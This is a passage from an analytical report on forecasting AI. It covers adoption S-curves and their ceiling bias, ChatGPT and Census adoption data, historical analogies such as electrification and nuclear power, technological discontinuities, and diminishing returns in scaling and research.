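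Effective compute can account for this case if the forecaster counts reasoning as algorithmic progress. But the forecaster then has to estimate the efficiency gain from GPT-5's results, so the estimate can't help predict them. Computation used to generate answers is harder to account for because it isn't part of training. The same model can score higher when a user pays for longer reasoning, so a given amount of training no longer corresponds to a single level of ability.

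The final training run also takes up a shrinking share of a company's budget. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a March 2026 finding that such runs account for a minority of what AI companies spend on compute for research and development. Most of the rest presumably pays for experiments, including those that lead to better algorithms, so compute and algorithmic progress don't grow independently. If a company's compute stopped growing, its algorithmic progress would probably slow as well, and a model that extrapolates each separately would miss that slowdown.

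Astral Codex Ten treats the arrival of reasoning models as minor for Cotra's forecast, since a change of this size makes little difference across 12 orders of magnitude. That is fair for a forecast that runs to 2050. But a thousandfold gain might now occur in two or three years, and over that period an advance that isn't reflected in training compute can determine whether a forecast is right.

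## Adoption curves for AI products

S-curves suit adoption because the number of possible users is finite, but forecasters of AI adoption have only a few years of data from which to judge where growth will level off.

### Why adoption follows an S-curve

The usual explanation is imitation within a limited population. People hear about a product from those who already have it, so sales grow with the number of owners. Each sale also removes a potential buyer, and eventually too few remain for sales to keep growing.

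Frank Bass turned this idea into an equation in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969) and tested it on eleven products:

dF/dt = (1 − F)·(p + q·F)

F is the share of eventual buyers who have already bought, and 1 − F is the share who haven't. In each period, each remaining buyer has a probability of roughly p + q·F of buying. The coefficient of innovation, p, is the part of that probability that doesn't depend on how many others have bought. The coefficient of imitation, q, measures how strongly existing owners influence the rest. If p is zero, the equation describes the logistic curve.

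*The dynamics of innovation diffusion* (Langrené, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the time from launch to peak sales as ln(q/p)/(p + q) when q is larger than p. Otherwise, sales are highest at launch and fall from then on, as they do for blockbuster films.

*The Bass Model*, by Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn, uses a room temperature control unit as an example, with p = 0.1, q = 0.41 and a market of 16 million units. The table below applies the equation one year at a time.

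| Year | Owners at the start (million) | Chance that a remaining buyer buys | Purchases (million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10% | 1.6 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 14% | 2.0 |
| 3 | 3.6 | 19% | 2.4 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 25% | 2.5 |
| 5 | 8.6 | 32% | 2.4 |
| 6 | 10.9 | 38% | 1.9 |

Each remaining buyer becomes more likely to buy every year, but purchases fall after the fourth year because so few buyers are left.

The basic model assumes a market of fixed size and counts only first purchases, so nobody ever stops being an adopter. This suits a thermostat better than a chatbot, which people can abandon at any time. Langrené and colleagues describe a version by Guarnera and Sebastiani in which a fraction μ of users leaves each year. If p is small enough to ignore, growth stops when new users just replace those who leave:

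q·F·(1 − F) = μ·F, so F = 1 − μ/q

With q = 0.4 and μ = 0.1, the number of users levels off at 75% of the market. A plateau in users therefore doesn't mean that everyone who might want the product is using it.

Adoption can also follow an S-curve when firms don't imitate each other. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) describes a family of models in which firms differ in size, skills and other respects that affect when adoption pays. Suppose the price of a technology falls steadily and most firms are medium-sized. A few large firms can afford it early, the medium-sized firms follow within a short period, and the smallest come last.

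Tankwa (2026), in *Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions*, regards the S-curve as a pattern that often appears in adoption data, but not as a law that every technology must follow or an explanation of what drives adoption. A good fit therefore can't show why people are adopting a product. If AI companies raised their prices, a forecaster who had only the curve could not estimate how many users they would lose. Tankwa also warns against treating totals, yearly additions and market shares as interchangeable, and against placing confidence in curves fitted to technologies still in their formative phase.

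### One shape for 120 technologies

Wagenvoort and colleagues tested how regular these curves are. They collected 1,362 historical records and kept 120, from canals to mobile phones, all for technologies that had reached at least 80% of their ceiling. They then fitted the Bertalanffy–Richards curve:

Y(t) = L / [1 + e^(−βk(t − t₀))]^(1/β)

L is the ceiling, k the initial growth rate and t₀ the date of the inflection point. The extra parameter β makes the curve asymmetric unless β = 1, which gives the ordinary logistic curve. The researchers chose β = 2/3 for every technology, which puts the inflection point at about 46% of the ceiling.

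With each record rescaled to the same ceiling, initial growth rate and inflection date, a single curve explained 93% of the variation. The shape may be universal, but each technology has its own ceiling and speed. This limits the result's use for forecasting, because rescaling a record requires knowing its ceiling.

The forecasting method estimates the unknown values with Bayesian statistics. It starts from growth rates and noise levels typical of the 120 technologies, then gives more weight to curves that match the new technology's data so far. This produces a range of possible futures, and the median is the forecast.

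The researchers tested the method with hindcasts that started when each technology had reached 5%, 10%, 25% or 50% of its eventual ceiling. The table shows the median errors from Wagenvoort's thesis, which contains a version of the study, converted to factors. An error factor of 2 means the forecast was double or half the true value.

| Share of the ceiling at the start | Bertalanffy–Richards | Logistic | Gompertz |
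|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| 10% | 2.1 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| 25% | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

According to the paper's abstract, the forecasts are typically accurate to within a factor of two, even from a 5% start. The errors in the thesis are somewhat larger, averaging a factor of 2.5 from a 5% start and about two from 10%. This is still good for forecasts that sometimes reach decades ahead.

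The Gompertz curve has the smallest errors from 10% onwards, but its forecasts are usually too low. From a 5% start, its typical forecast was about half the true value. Farmer had used this curve in a talk on an earlier version of the study, which covered 47 technologies. The thesis suggests that the curve can look better than it is because averaging many technologies with different speeds produces a Gompertz-like curve even when none of them follows one. The Bass model also forecast far too little adoption, but the researchers hadn't adjusted its starting assumptions and drew no strong conclusion from the result.

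At first, adoption exceeded the top of the forecast range too often, so the researchers widened the ranges. To check this adjustment, they recalculated it leaving out one technology at a time, and the ranges remained about as reliable.

A harder problem is that all 120 technologies succeeded. Lilien and colleagues warn that such data make any new product's prospects look too good. A new AI product that seems to be at 5% of its ceiling might be at 60% and later fail, and the database contains no such cases. Even a successful technology's position on the curve can be very uncertain. After about 50 years of data, the method puts solar power between 0.3% and 14% of its eventual ceiling.

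### Why early S-curve forecasts are too low

To find out why conventional S-curve forecasts so often underestimate later growth, Wagenvoort simulated 10,000 noisy logistic curves with a known ceiling and fitted new curves to the early part of each. When the data stopped at 5% of the ceiling, the median estimated ceiling was only 40% of the true value. The bias persisted until the data covered 30% to 40% of the curve.

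As with the logistic curves for AI capability, a curve with a much too low ceiling can still match early data if its inflection point is also too early. In these simulations, the true inflection point was ten years after the last observation, but in the typical fit it was seven years after. The forecast follows the true curve until adoption reaches about 20% of the true ceiling, then falls below the curve.

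This explains why estimates of the ceiling are unreliable, but not why they tend to be too low. Wagenvoort attributes this bias to the shape of S-curves when the data end early. His evidence comes from simulations, not a proof, but the bias appeared with three kinds of noise and with both logistic and Gompertz curves.

The estimated ceiling also depends on the fitting method. When Wagenvoort minimised squared errors in the adoption figures themselves, the median estimate was 0.7 times the true ceiling, but the middle half of the estimates ranged from 0.2 to 20 times the true value. Ge and colleagues used the same type of fit for METR's time horizons.

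Wagenvoort proposes that forecasters correct this bias by simulating new curves with the estimated growth rate and noise, measuring how far the fitted ceilings fall short, and raising the original estimate accordingly. The correction removed most of the bias in simulations with little noise. For electric cars, the method gives a forecast of about 70% of new sales in 2030, up from about 20% in 2024. Wagenvoort offers this forecast as an illustration, which uses only 15 yearly figures that are about four times as noisy as the main simulations. He expects the same bias to affect forecasts of AI adoption.

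### ChatGPT's weekly users

OpenAI reported 500 million weekly users of ChatGPT in March 2025 and 800 million in October 2025. A logistic curve has three unknowns, so these two figures determine it only once the forecaster has chosen a ceiling.

Suppose the ceiling is 2 billion. The ratio of current users to those still to come was 500/1,500, or 1/3, in March and 800/1,200, or 2/3, in October. On a logistic curve this ratio grows at a constant percentage rate, so it doubles every seven months. Eleven months later, in September 2026, it would be

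(2/3) × 2^(11/7) = 1.98

That corresponds to 66% of the ceiling, or 1.33 billion users. The other forecasts in the table use the same two figures.

| Curve through the two figures | Forecast for September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Straight line | 1.27 billion |
| Logistic with a ceiling of 2 billion | 1.33 billion |
| Logistic with a ceiling of 5 billion | 1.54 billion |
| Exponential | 1.67 billion |

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion, which was below every forecast. The straight-line forecast came closest. This doesn't contradict Wagenvoort's finding, which concerns ceilings estimated from data, because the ceilings here were assumed.

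Growth between the two figures averaged about 7% a month, but two points are too few to determine the shape of the curve. A straight line, an exponential and a logistic curve with any ceiling above 800 million can all pass through both exactly. The growth rate is also uncertain when a forecaster knows only the month of each figure. If the interval was closer to six months than seven, the exponential forecast rises to 1.9 billion.

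The third figure shows that growth slowed to just under 4% a month. A logistic curve through all three figures has a ceiling of about 1.5 billion, but the exact fit is no evidence for it, since a curve with three unknowns can usually pass through three points. The ceiling is also sensitive to rounding. If the reported 1.2 billion was rounded from a number between 1.15 and 1.25 billion, the ceiling could be anywhere from 1.3 to 1.6 billion. Lilien and colleagues ask for at least four observations to fit the Bass model and advise estimating market size separately, for example with a survey of what people intend to buy.

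ChatGPT's user numbers could level off while overall AI adoption keeps growing. OpenAI stops counting people who switch to Google's Gemini, but they still use AI, so slower growth for ChatGPT may reflect competition rather than market saturation.

### US firms in the Census Bureau survey

The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. Until November 2025, it asked only about using AI to produce goods or services. It then changed the question to cover any business function, so a firm that uses AI only for its accounts or marketing can now answer yes.

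The change of question broke the series. Suppose 10% of firms had said yes to the old question and 18% said yes to the new one a month later. A forecaster who joined the two would see adoption nearly double in a month, even if no firm had changed what it does, and any curve fitted across the break would be too steep.

The share of firms using AI, measured with a consistent question, rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and the economist Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment*, both from August 2026. If all firms will eventually adopt AI, a logistic curve through these two values reaches 50% about 3.4 years after the second, though rounding alone could put the wait anywhere from 2.6 to 4.6 years. If only half of all firms have any use for AI, the curve approaches 50% but never reaches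 it.

Firms' adoption appears to be growing more slowly than ChatGPT's user base, at about 35% a year compared with 56%. However, the two measures count different things, since an employee who uses ChatGPT at home adds to OpenAI's figure without changing the employer's answer to the Census Bureau.

### Access, regular use and economic effect

A firm where one person tried a chatbot and a firm that has automated half its work can both answer yes when the Census Bureau asks whether they use AI. Economists distinguish the number of adopters from how intensively each adopter uses a technology, and the two can develop very differently.

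Fink and colleagues examined 31 technologies in 139 countries over two centuries. They found that the average adoption lag, the delay before an invention reaches a country, fell from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented after 2000. Some of this fall may reflect limited data, since a 40-year lag in adopting an invention from 2005 can't be observed until 2045. The gap in intensity of use has not closed in the same way, and developing economies use the technologies they adopt about 53% as intensively as advanced economies do. That gap has widened for older technologies, though it shows signs of narrowing for the newest.

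In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2017) also distinguish a technology's arrival from its use. They attribute the growing income gap between rich and poor countries in the twentieth century to differences in how intensively countries used technologies, even though delays in adopting them became more similar. By their account, a forecast of when a technology would arrive would have been a poor guide to its economic effect.

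*Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, which covers about 115 technologies in over 150 countries, reports that a technology's spread is no longer logistic once the measure includes how intensively people use it. The share of households with a telephone cannot exceed 100 percent, but the number of calls each household makes has no similar limit.

Tom's Hardware reported that the number of tokens processed by AI models grew more than 25-fold in a year, while ChatGPT's weekly users grew 1.5-fold in eleven months. The comparison is rough because the token figure covers more than ChatGPT, but much of the growth in tokens probably came from heavier use, including by AI agents that run without a person typing each request.

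Access to an AI product, regular use of it and the time it saves can grow at very different rates. Suppose a company with 1,000 employees buys everyone an AI subscription, so access goes from zero to 100% in a day. A year later, 300 employees use it every week, and each saves one hour of a 40-hour week. The company saves 300 of its 40,000 weekly hours, or 0.75%. Two years after that, 600 employees use it every week and each saves five hours, for a total of 7.5%. Over those two years, access stayed at 100%, the number of regular users doubled and the time saved grew tenfold.

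Saved hours become an economic gain only if the company puts them to use. Fink and colleagues note that businesses often have to reorganise their work or develop new management practices before they get the full benefit of a technology. If the 600 employees spend their five hours checking the AI's mistakes, the company's output will not rise even though its number of regular users has doubled.

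## Analogies with electricity, nuclear power and other technologies

Forecasters who expect AI to change the economy slowly often compare it with electricity, which took about forty years to make American factories much more productive. An analogy can supply a forecast where there is no trend to extend, but it can also mislead, because people tend to stop looking once they find a case that supports their view. When the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery in Maine, its officials relied on a single comparison, with the British port of Milford Haven, which had not been operating long enough to show that it was safe. In 1996 a supertanker ran aground near Milford Haven and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

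### Structured analogies

Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, proposed a procedure that makes experts consider several cases before anyone produces a forecast.

1. An organiser writes a short, neutral description of the situation and, if possible, lists the ways it could turn out.

2. The organiser recruits experts, preferably at least five, who are likely to know of similar cases.

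3. Each expert describes as many similar cases as possible.

4. The expert notes how each case resembles the situation and how it differs, rates the similarity from 0 to 10, and picks the listed outcome closest to what happened in that case.

5. The organiser turns these answers into a forecast by a rule chosen in advance, such as taking the outcome of the case that the expert rated most similar.

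Green and Armstrong tested the procedure on eight real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute, a hostile takeover and a quarrel between two countries over river water. According to their 2004 working paper, they disguised the conflicts where necessary and discarded answers from experts who recognised them. Each conflict had three to six possible outcomes for the experts to choose from.

| Method | Forecasts | Average accuracy |
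|---|---|---|
| Choosing at random | – | 28% |
| Unaided expert judgement | 106 | 32% |
| Structured analogies, all | 97 | 46% |
| Expert thought of one analogy | 53 | 38% |
| Expert thought of two or more | 44 | 56% |
| Two or more, with direct experience of the closest | 23 | 60% |

Structured analogies did better than unaided judgement on seven of the eight conflicts, but two conflicts account for about three quarters of the average gain. Without those two, the averages would be 36% for structured analogies and 31% for unaided judgement. Green and Armstrong also did not assign experts to the methods at random.

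The fixed rule seems to have helped. In 22 cases, an expert's personal forecast contradicted the expert's own analogies. Those forecasts were right 25% of the time, while the rule, applied to those experts' analogies, was right 45% of the time. Neither long experience of managing conflicts nor discussing the problem with others improved accuracy.

An expert using the procedure to forecast how soon AI will raise productivity might rate electrification 7 for similarity, smartphones 6 and nuclear power 4, which gives a delay of several decades. Raising the rating for smartphones to 8 shortens the forecast to a few years. The procedure makes this judgement visible but can't show which rating is right. The most accurate forecasts in the experiment also came from people who had lived through their closest analogy, and nobody working today has experience of running a factory during electrification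 around 1910.

### Why factory electrification took decades

*The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990) is the best-known account of the delay between the introduction of electric power and its effect on productivity. Edison introduced his light bulb in 1879, and generating stations opened in New York and London in 1881. Around 1900, electric motors supplied only about 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they took roughly two more decades to reach 50%. Manufacturing productivity did not surge until the 1920s.

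The main obstacle was factory design. In a steam-powered factory, a single large engine drove every machine through shafts and belts, all running at the same speed. Owners therefore stacked the work on several floors around the engine, as History News Network explains in its summary of David's argument. Replacing the steam engine with one big electric motor saved some energy but changed nothing else.

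The larger gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Machines could then stand in the order of the work, often in cheaper single-storey buildings, and a worker could stop one without stopping the rest. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, dates this shift to between 1880 and 1930 and concludes that the energy savings mattered less than the extra output from the same capital and labour. But owners with serviceable steam-era buildings had little reason to abandon them, so much of the change waited until old factories wore out.

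David's account predicts a long delay followed by a surge. A forecaster who judged electricity in 1900 by its effect on productivity would have badly underestimated it.

### How well the analogy fits AI

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) apply this history to AI in *AI as Normal Technology*. They count even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the word doesn't imply small effects. They argue that AI produces benefits and harms only when people use it, and that institutions, laws and habits limit how quickly people can adopt it.

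In slides for a World Bank talk, Narayanan divides the process into four stages. Researchers develop a method, such as a language model. Companies build products with it, such as an AI code editor. Individuals then start using the products, and finally organisations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own speed limit, and he expects the full effects to take decades.

For the analogy to hold, AI has to share the features that delayed electrification. It shares some of them.

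| Feature | Factory electrification | AI software |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | Needed power stations, wiring and motors | Reaches anyone with an internet connection on the day of release |
| Old equipment | Owners kept steam-era buildings until they wore out | Runs on existing computers, though old software and records can get in the way |
| Organisation of work | Engineers had to rearrange whole factories | Firms have to change who does what, and who checks it |
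| New competitors | Had to build a factory | Can start with little capital |
| Help from the technology itself | A motor couldn't plan a new factory | AI can write the software that connects it to a firm's systems |

Of the causes of electricity's delay, the need to reorganise work applies most closely to software and the need to replace buildings least. How much this shortens the delay for software depends on how much of the original 40 years each cause accounts for, which can't be worked out from David's dates. If waiting for old buildings to wear out caused 25 of those years, software might take 15 years, and if it caused only ten, software might take 30.

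The last row of the table could matter most. If AI becomes good at redesigning how a firm works, it will weaken the obstacle that the analogy depends on, but it would still not change a law that requires a doctor to sign a prescription.

Electricity also provides more than one analogy. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) ask whether generative AI is more like the light bulb or the dynamo. The light bulb raised productivity growth only while people were adopting it, whereas the dynamo's effect on growth lasted longer. A forecaster who lists electricity as a similar case therefore still has to choose between a temporary and a lasting rise in growth.

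### Replies to critics

Narayanan and Kapoor answered their critics in September 2025 with a guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. One critic, Scott Alexander, thinks the dispute depends on recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly improves its own design. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the main limits on AI lie outside the technology, so AI can't remove them by improving its design. They concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

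Another objection is that people are adopting AI at record speed, since ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that access is not the same as use. Almost a year after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users chose one on any given day. They accept that instant delivery probably speeds up adoption slightly, but say it feels dramatically faster because people have to decide immediately whether to use each new feature.

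Reasoning models are a mixed example. According to the guide, their use rose dramatically when OpenAI released GPT-5, which chooses automatically whether to reason at length. This one product change removed much of a barrier to use that had lasted nearly a year. The barrier came from the product's design, and design barriers can be removed much faster than those that require a firm to reorganise.

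The two also disagree with Alexander about the limits of human ability. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Alexander objects that evolution had no reason to make humans as good as possible at either. They reply that human intelligence is special because people master their tools, including AI, not because of their biology.

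Those are among their few testable predictions. They expect the world in 2027 to be much like 2025, but decline to describe 2035 or 2045. They call their view "almost tautological" for those who share it, and say that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of it, because it concerns AI's effects and not its abilities. This makes the thesis hard to refute in the short term. A large rise in productivity across many industries within a few years would count strongly against it, but a slow start would fit both their view and a forecast of a surge in 2030.

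Narayanan and Kapoor offer some evidence that AI's abilities are easier to forecast than its effects. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, published predictions for the years up to 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor call his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate" but say his predictions about its effects on society mostly pointed in the wrong direction, a criticism Kokotajlo accepted.

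The guide is the latest full statement of their position, and they planned to finish a book on it in late 2026. In May 2026, *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026) called whether AI is normal the fundamental question. *AI is not normal technology* (2026), an essay on LessWrong, suggests that their view is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may explain the view's popularity, but it isn't evidence about whether AI resembles electricity.

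### Nuclear power

Electricity is an analogy for a technology that succeeds slowly. Nuclear power shows that costs can rise as an industry gains experience, since it became two or three times as expensive over its history.

In terms of Wright's law, the learning rate was negative. For example, if cumulative capacity had doubled five times while the cost rose 2.5-fold, each doubling would have made a reactor's electricity about 20% more expensive.

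Part of the rise in cost paid for greater safety. Regulators added requirements, especially after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, and builders sometimes had to alter half-finished plants. Delays were also expensive because the builder pays interest on borrowed money before the plant earns anything. At 8% interest, with spending spread evenly, stretching construction from five years to ten raises the final cost by about 25%, even if the plant needs no extra steel or labour. Many American plants also had unique designs, which limited what builders could learn from one to the next.

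The AI counterpart would be a rise in the full cost of completing a fixed task to an accepted standard, even as chips and algorithms improved. Higher spending on training frontier models doesn't count, because it pays for better models.

If the total cost of using AI rises, required human checks are the most plausible cause. Suppose a task costs $1 in AI use and $5 in human checking. If the price of AI falls tenfold, the total falls only from $6 to $5.10. If regulators then require a second reviewer after a serious accident, the total rises to $10.10.

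Rules that apply once per model would have a much smaller effect. A power company has to satisfy regulators at every reactor, but a developer can test a model once and then serve millions of people. If a model gives 100 billion answers, a $100 million safety test adds a tenth of a cent to each. In this respect AI resembles mass-produced solar panels more than reactors. Prices for a fixed benchmark score are still falling several-fold a year, so AI shows no sign yet of nuclear power's rising costs, although those prices leave out the cost of checking.

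### Sudden jumps in past technologies

Progress can also jump ahead of its trend. To estimate how often this happens, the research group AI Impacts collected historical cases as a reference class for AI. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) measures each jump by the years of normal progress it skipped. For example, if a record had been rising by two units a year and then rose by 200 in five years, it made 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years.

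| Finding | Number |
|---|---|
| Trends examined | 38 |
| Trends with a jump of at least 10 years | 20 |
| Trends with a jump of at least 100 years | 15 |
| Trends with a jump of at least 100 years that clearly broke from the past trend | 12 |
| Separate events behind those clear, large jumps | 10 |

Nuclear weapons raised the energy released per weight of explosive by about as much as 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, while the ratings of chess programs never jumped by as much as ten years of progress between 1984 and 2018.

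For AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress in history*, researchers looked for technologies whose progress seemed likely to have jumped, such as the cotton gin, and asked other people to suggest more. They therefore describe their result as a loose upper bound on how often similar trends jump. Katja Grace wrote in the paper that she would be surprised if further checking led to more than three events being added to or removed from the list of ten.

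Even as an upper bound, the result is hard to convert into a probability for AI. The average trend had 0.001 clear, large jumps a year, which suggests about a 1% chance of one over a decade. But 1.4% of new data points were such jumps, so if an AI measure sets 30 new records in a decade, the chance of at least one is about one in three. The estimates differ because the long historical records have few data points spread over many years, while AI has many data points in few years.

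The number of jumps also depends on the assumed trend. The tonnage of the British navy's largest ships jumped ahead by ten or more years of progress eleven times if the trend is assumed to be linear or exponential. A hyperbolic curve through the same data leaves no such jumps.

The choice of measure matters too. Large jumps occurred in 11 of 16 trends that tracked one feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, but in none of the six that tracked how well a product served its main purpose, such as how much cotton a worker could clean in a day. Six trends are too few to be conclusive, but they suggest that scores on a narrow AI test could jump without a similar jump in usefulness.

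Years of progress are a poor unit for measuring jumps in AI's fastest trends. A time horizon that doubles every four months grows about a billionfold in ten years, so even a "moderate" jump, which is ten years of progress at once, would require a billionfold gain. The arrival of reasoning models brought a far smaller gain. AI could therefore transform the economy very quickly without a jump by this definition.

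### The case against extrapolating from present abilities

The analogies and trends discussed so far start from something that already exists. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, an essay for Epoch AI, Erdil (2025) argues that this leads forecasters to underestimate AI. He accepts that extrapolation often works for tasks AI can already do to some extent. His objection is about tasks AI can't yet do, which he expects to provide most of its future economic value.

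Erdil's main evidence is a series of failed forecasts. In an influential 2013 paper on jobs and computers, Frey and Osborne assumed that computers could do only what programmers could spell out in rules, and deep learning soon proved them wrong. In the late 2010s, economists described AI as a cheap way to make predictions, shortly before it began to write text and draw pictures. The AI researcher Andrew Ng's 2016 table of what AI could do included neither programming nor mathematics. Erdil picked these cases because the forecasts failed, so they show that the mistake happens but not how often.

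He applies the argument to an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expected AI to raise economic output by about 0.7% over ten years. Erdil reconstructs the calculation roughly as

gain = share of tasks exposed to AI × share worth automating × productivity gain on those tasks

Acemoglu's inputs give 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.176, or about 0.8%. Erdil considers that reasonable for a technology that stays much like the language models of 2024. But the first two inputs, the exposed share and the share worth automating, describe what AI could do when researchers measured them. If better AI raised them to 60% and 50%, the same formula would give 5.3%.

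Erdil proposes instead to estimate how hard each task is, using the human brain as proof that the task is possible. Developers can already match the computation that a brain performs by the age of 30, about 10²⁴ FLOP, and on most tasks they can match the data a person learns from. They lack an equally good learning algorithm. Evolution found one using at most 10⁴⁵ FLOP, and AI developers have so far used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ in total. Erdil assumes that each further factor of ten is equally likely to be the one that yields such an algorithm. If the total computation used grows a thousandfold by 2030, developers will cover three of the remaining 15 to 19 factors of ten, which gives a 16% to 20% chance of finding one. He halves this to about 10% to allow for errors in the model, then adds that the true figure should be significantly higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm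 with more computation.

Erdil's criticism of extrapolation is more convincing than the calculation he offers in its place, which has the same weakness as Cotra's biological anchors. No data exist on how much search is needed to find a good algorithm. If it takes at least 10³⁵ FLOP, the chance of finding one this way by 2030 is zero.

His argument is also compatible with much of Narayanan and Kapoor's, because he is forecasting what AI will be able to do and they are forecasting how long people will take to use it. AI could gain many unexpected abilities by 2030 while most firms are still reorganising to use the abilities it had in 2026.

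### Doubts about long-range prediction

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, go further and doubt that data can settle the dispute at all. The two Georgetown University political scientists divide the debate into "transformationalists", who expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) to transform society, and "skeptics". In their view, both sides depend on answers to three questions that science cannot prove:

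- Can a machine be intelligent, and could people tell if it were?
- How far back should a forecaster look for trends, and how far ahead can they be extended?
- Will innovation speed up, keep a steady pace or stagnate?

They place the heavier burden of proof on the transformationalists, who have to be right on all three questions. If each answer independently had an 80% chance of being right, all three would be right only about half the time.

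Forecasts of runaway growth and forecasts of a plateau have both failed before. The historian Henry Adams extrapolated the growth of coal mining to human thought and in 1909 predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. In 2005 Theodore Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72%, but about 92% of Americans now use the internet. Modis had called his forecast notional. His error is consistent with Wagenvoort's simulations, in which S-curves fitted to early data usually put the ceiling too low.

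Fisher and Severini also warn that belief in AGI can help bring it about. Companies and governments that consider AGI inevitable race to build it first, which speeds up the progress they forecast. Spending on AI depends heavily on what investors expect, whereas Adams's writing about coal did not affect its output.

They set a heavier burden of proof than necessary. An employer who wants to automate a job needs to know only whether the machine does the work, not whether it is truly intelligent. A few more years of progress might also be enough for AI to transform society, even without endless exponential growth. Their criticism applies mainly to forecasts decades ahead. A forecast of next year's time horizon or token price relies on much weaker assumptions, and anyone can check it a year later.

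## Whether AI research meets diminishing returns

Fisher and Severini think nobody can prove whether innovation will speed up or stagnate, but researchers can measure what has happened in AI so far. Forecasters who expect a slowdown may mean that extra computation reduces a model's errors less and less, that each advance takes more researchers than the last, or that a slightly more accurate model is only slightly more useful. The evidence for diminishing returns to computation and research effort is good. The claim about usefulness is often wrong, because a small gain in accuracy can let a model complete much longer tasks.

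### Scaling laws

Epoch AI's Direct Approach used a scaling law for a language model's prediction error. Leaving aside the error that even a perfect model would make, a simplified version is

error = k·C^(−α)

Here C is training compute, and k and α are constants. If α is 0.05, for example, ten times the compute multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05) = 0.89, a cut of 11%. Halving the error takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20, or about a million, times the compute.

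Under this formula, every tenfold increase in compute cuts the remaining error by 11%, so returns diminish from the start but never collapse. The formula alone doesn't give a date for a plateau, because that depends on how many more times developers can afford to multiply their compute by ten.

### Why small gains can have large effects

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, relate a model's accuracy on a single step to the number of steps it can complete. Suppose that each step succeeds with probability p, whatever happened on the others, and that any mistake ruins the task. The chance of completing n steps is then pⁿ, and setting this to one half gives

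n = ln 0.5 / ln p

| Accuracy per step | Steps completed with 50% probability |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 |

The gain in accuracy shrinks from 9 percentage points to 0.9 and then 0.09, but the task gets about ten times longer each time. Someone who looked only at scores on short questions would think progress had almost stopped.

Doubling the length of the tasks a model can complete requires halving its error rate per step. If errors per step followed the scaling law with an exponent of 0.05, halving them would take about a million times the compute. METR's time horizons have doubled every few months while training compute grew about fivefold a year, so errors on the steps that matter must have fallen much faster than this scaling law predicts. Better training methods, such as reinforcement learning, are a likely reason.

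Real tasks also break both of the formula's assumptions. Models can correct their own mistakes. If a model makes a mistake on 1% of steps but fixes nine out of ten, only 0.1% of steps leave a lasting error, and the length of task it can complete half the time rises from 69 steps to 693.

Errors can also cluster in a few attempts. Suppose a model gets 0.1% of steps wrong in nine attempts out of ten, but misinterprets the task in the tenth and gets 9.1% wrong. Its average error rate is still 1%, but it has an even chance of completing about 590 steps. An employer who needs 95% reliability gains little, because at that level the model can complete only six steps, compared with five if its errors were independent.

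METR's data allow a rough check of whether errors are independent. If they are, a model's 80% time horizon should be 32% of its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet that would be 19 minutes, and METR measured about 15. This is close to the prediction, and clustered errors would produce a shortfall in the same direction.

Sinha and colleagues tested models on a task that needs no planning. They gave each model a dictionary that paired five-letter words with numbers, named one word per turn, and asked for a running total. Nearly every model got the first turn right, but even the best in this test, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. When the researchers planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes in later ones. Larger models had the same weakness, but models that reasoned before answering did not. Because the effect begins only after a mistake,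 it matters most in work where a model can still recover from one.

In another test, models had to add up many numbers in one turn and be right at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If the steps were independent, these results would imply per-step accuracies of 99.99%, 99.95% and 99.8%, differences that would be hard to detect in a short test. Adding numbers is much simpler than real work, and the researchers consider success at it necessary but not sufficient for long practical tasks.

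### More researchers for each advance

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) provides the standard evidence on research effort. It treats growth as the number of researchers multiplied by the productivity of each. Doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) puts the decline in productivity at about 6.8% a year.

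Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* questions whether "harder" is the right word for what has happened to finding ideas. After 25 doublings, a chip is more than 30 million times as dense as before, and the next doubling adds as much density as all the earlier ones combined, so it would be surprising if that took no extra effort. This is a fair objection to the claim that researchers have become worse at finding ideas. It matters less for forecasting, because anyone who extends an exponential trend needs to know what sustains the percentage growth, which for chips was a growing workforce.

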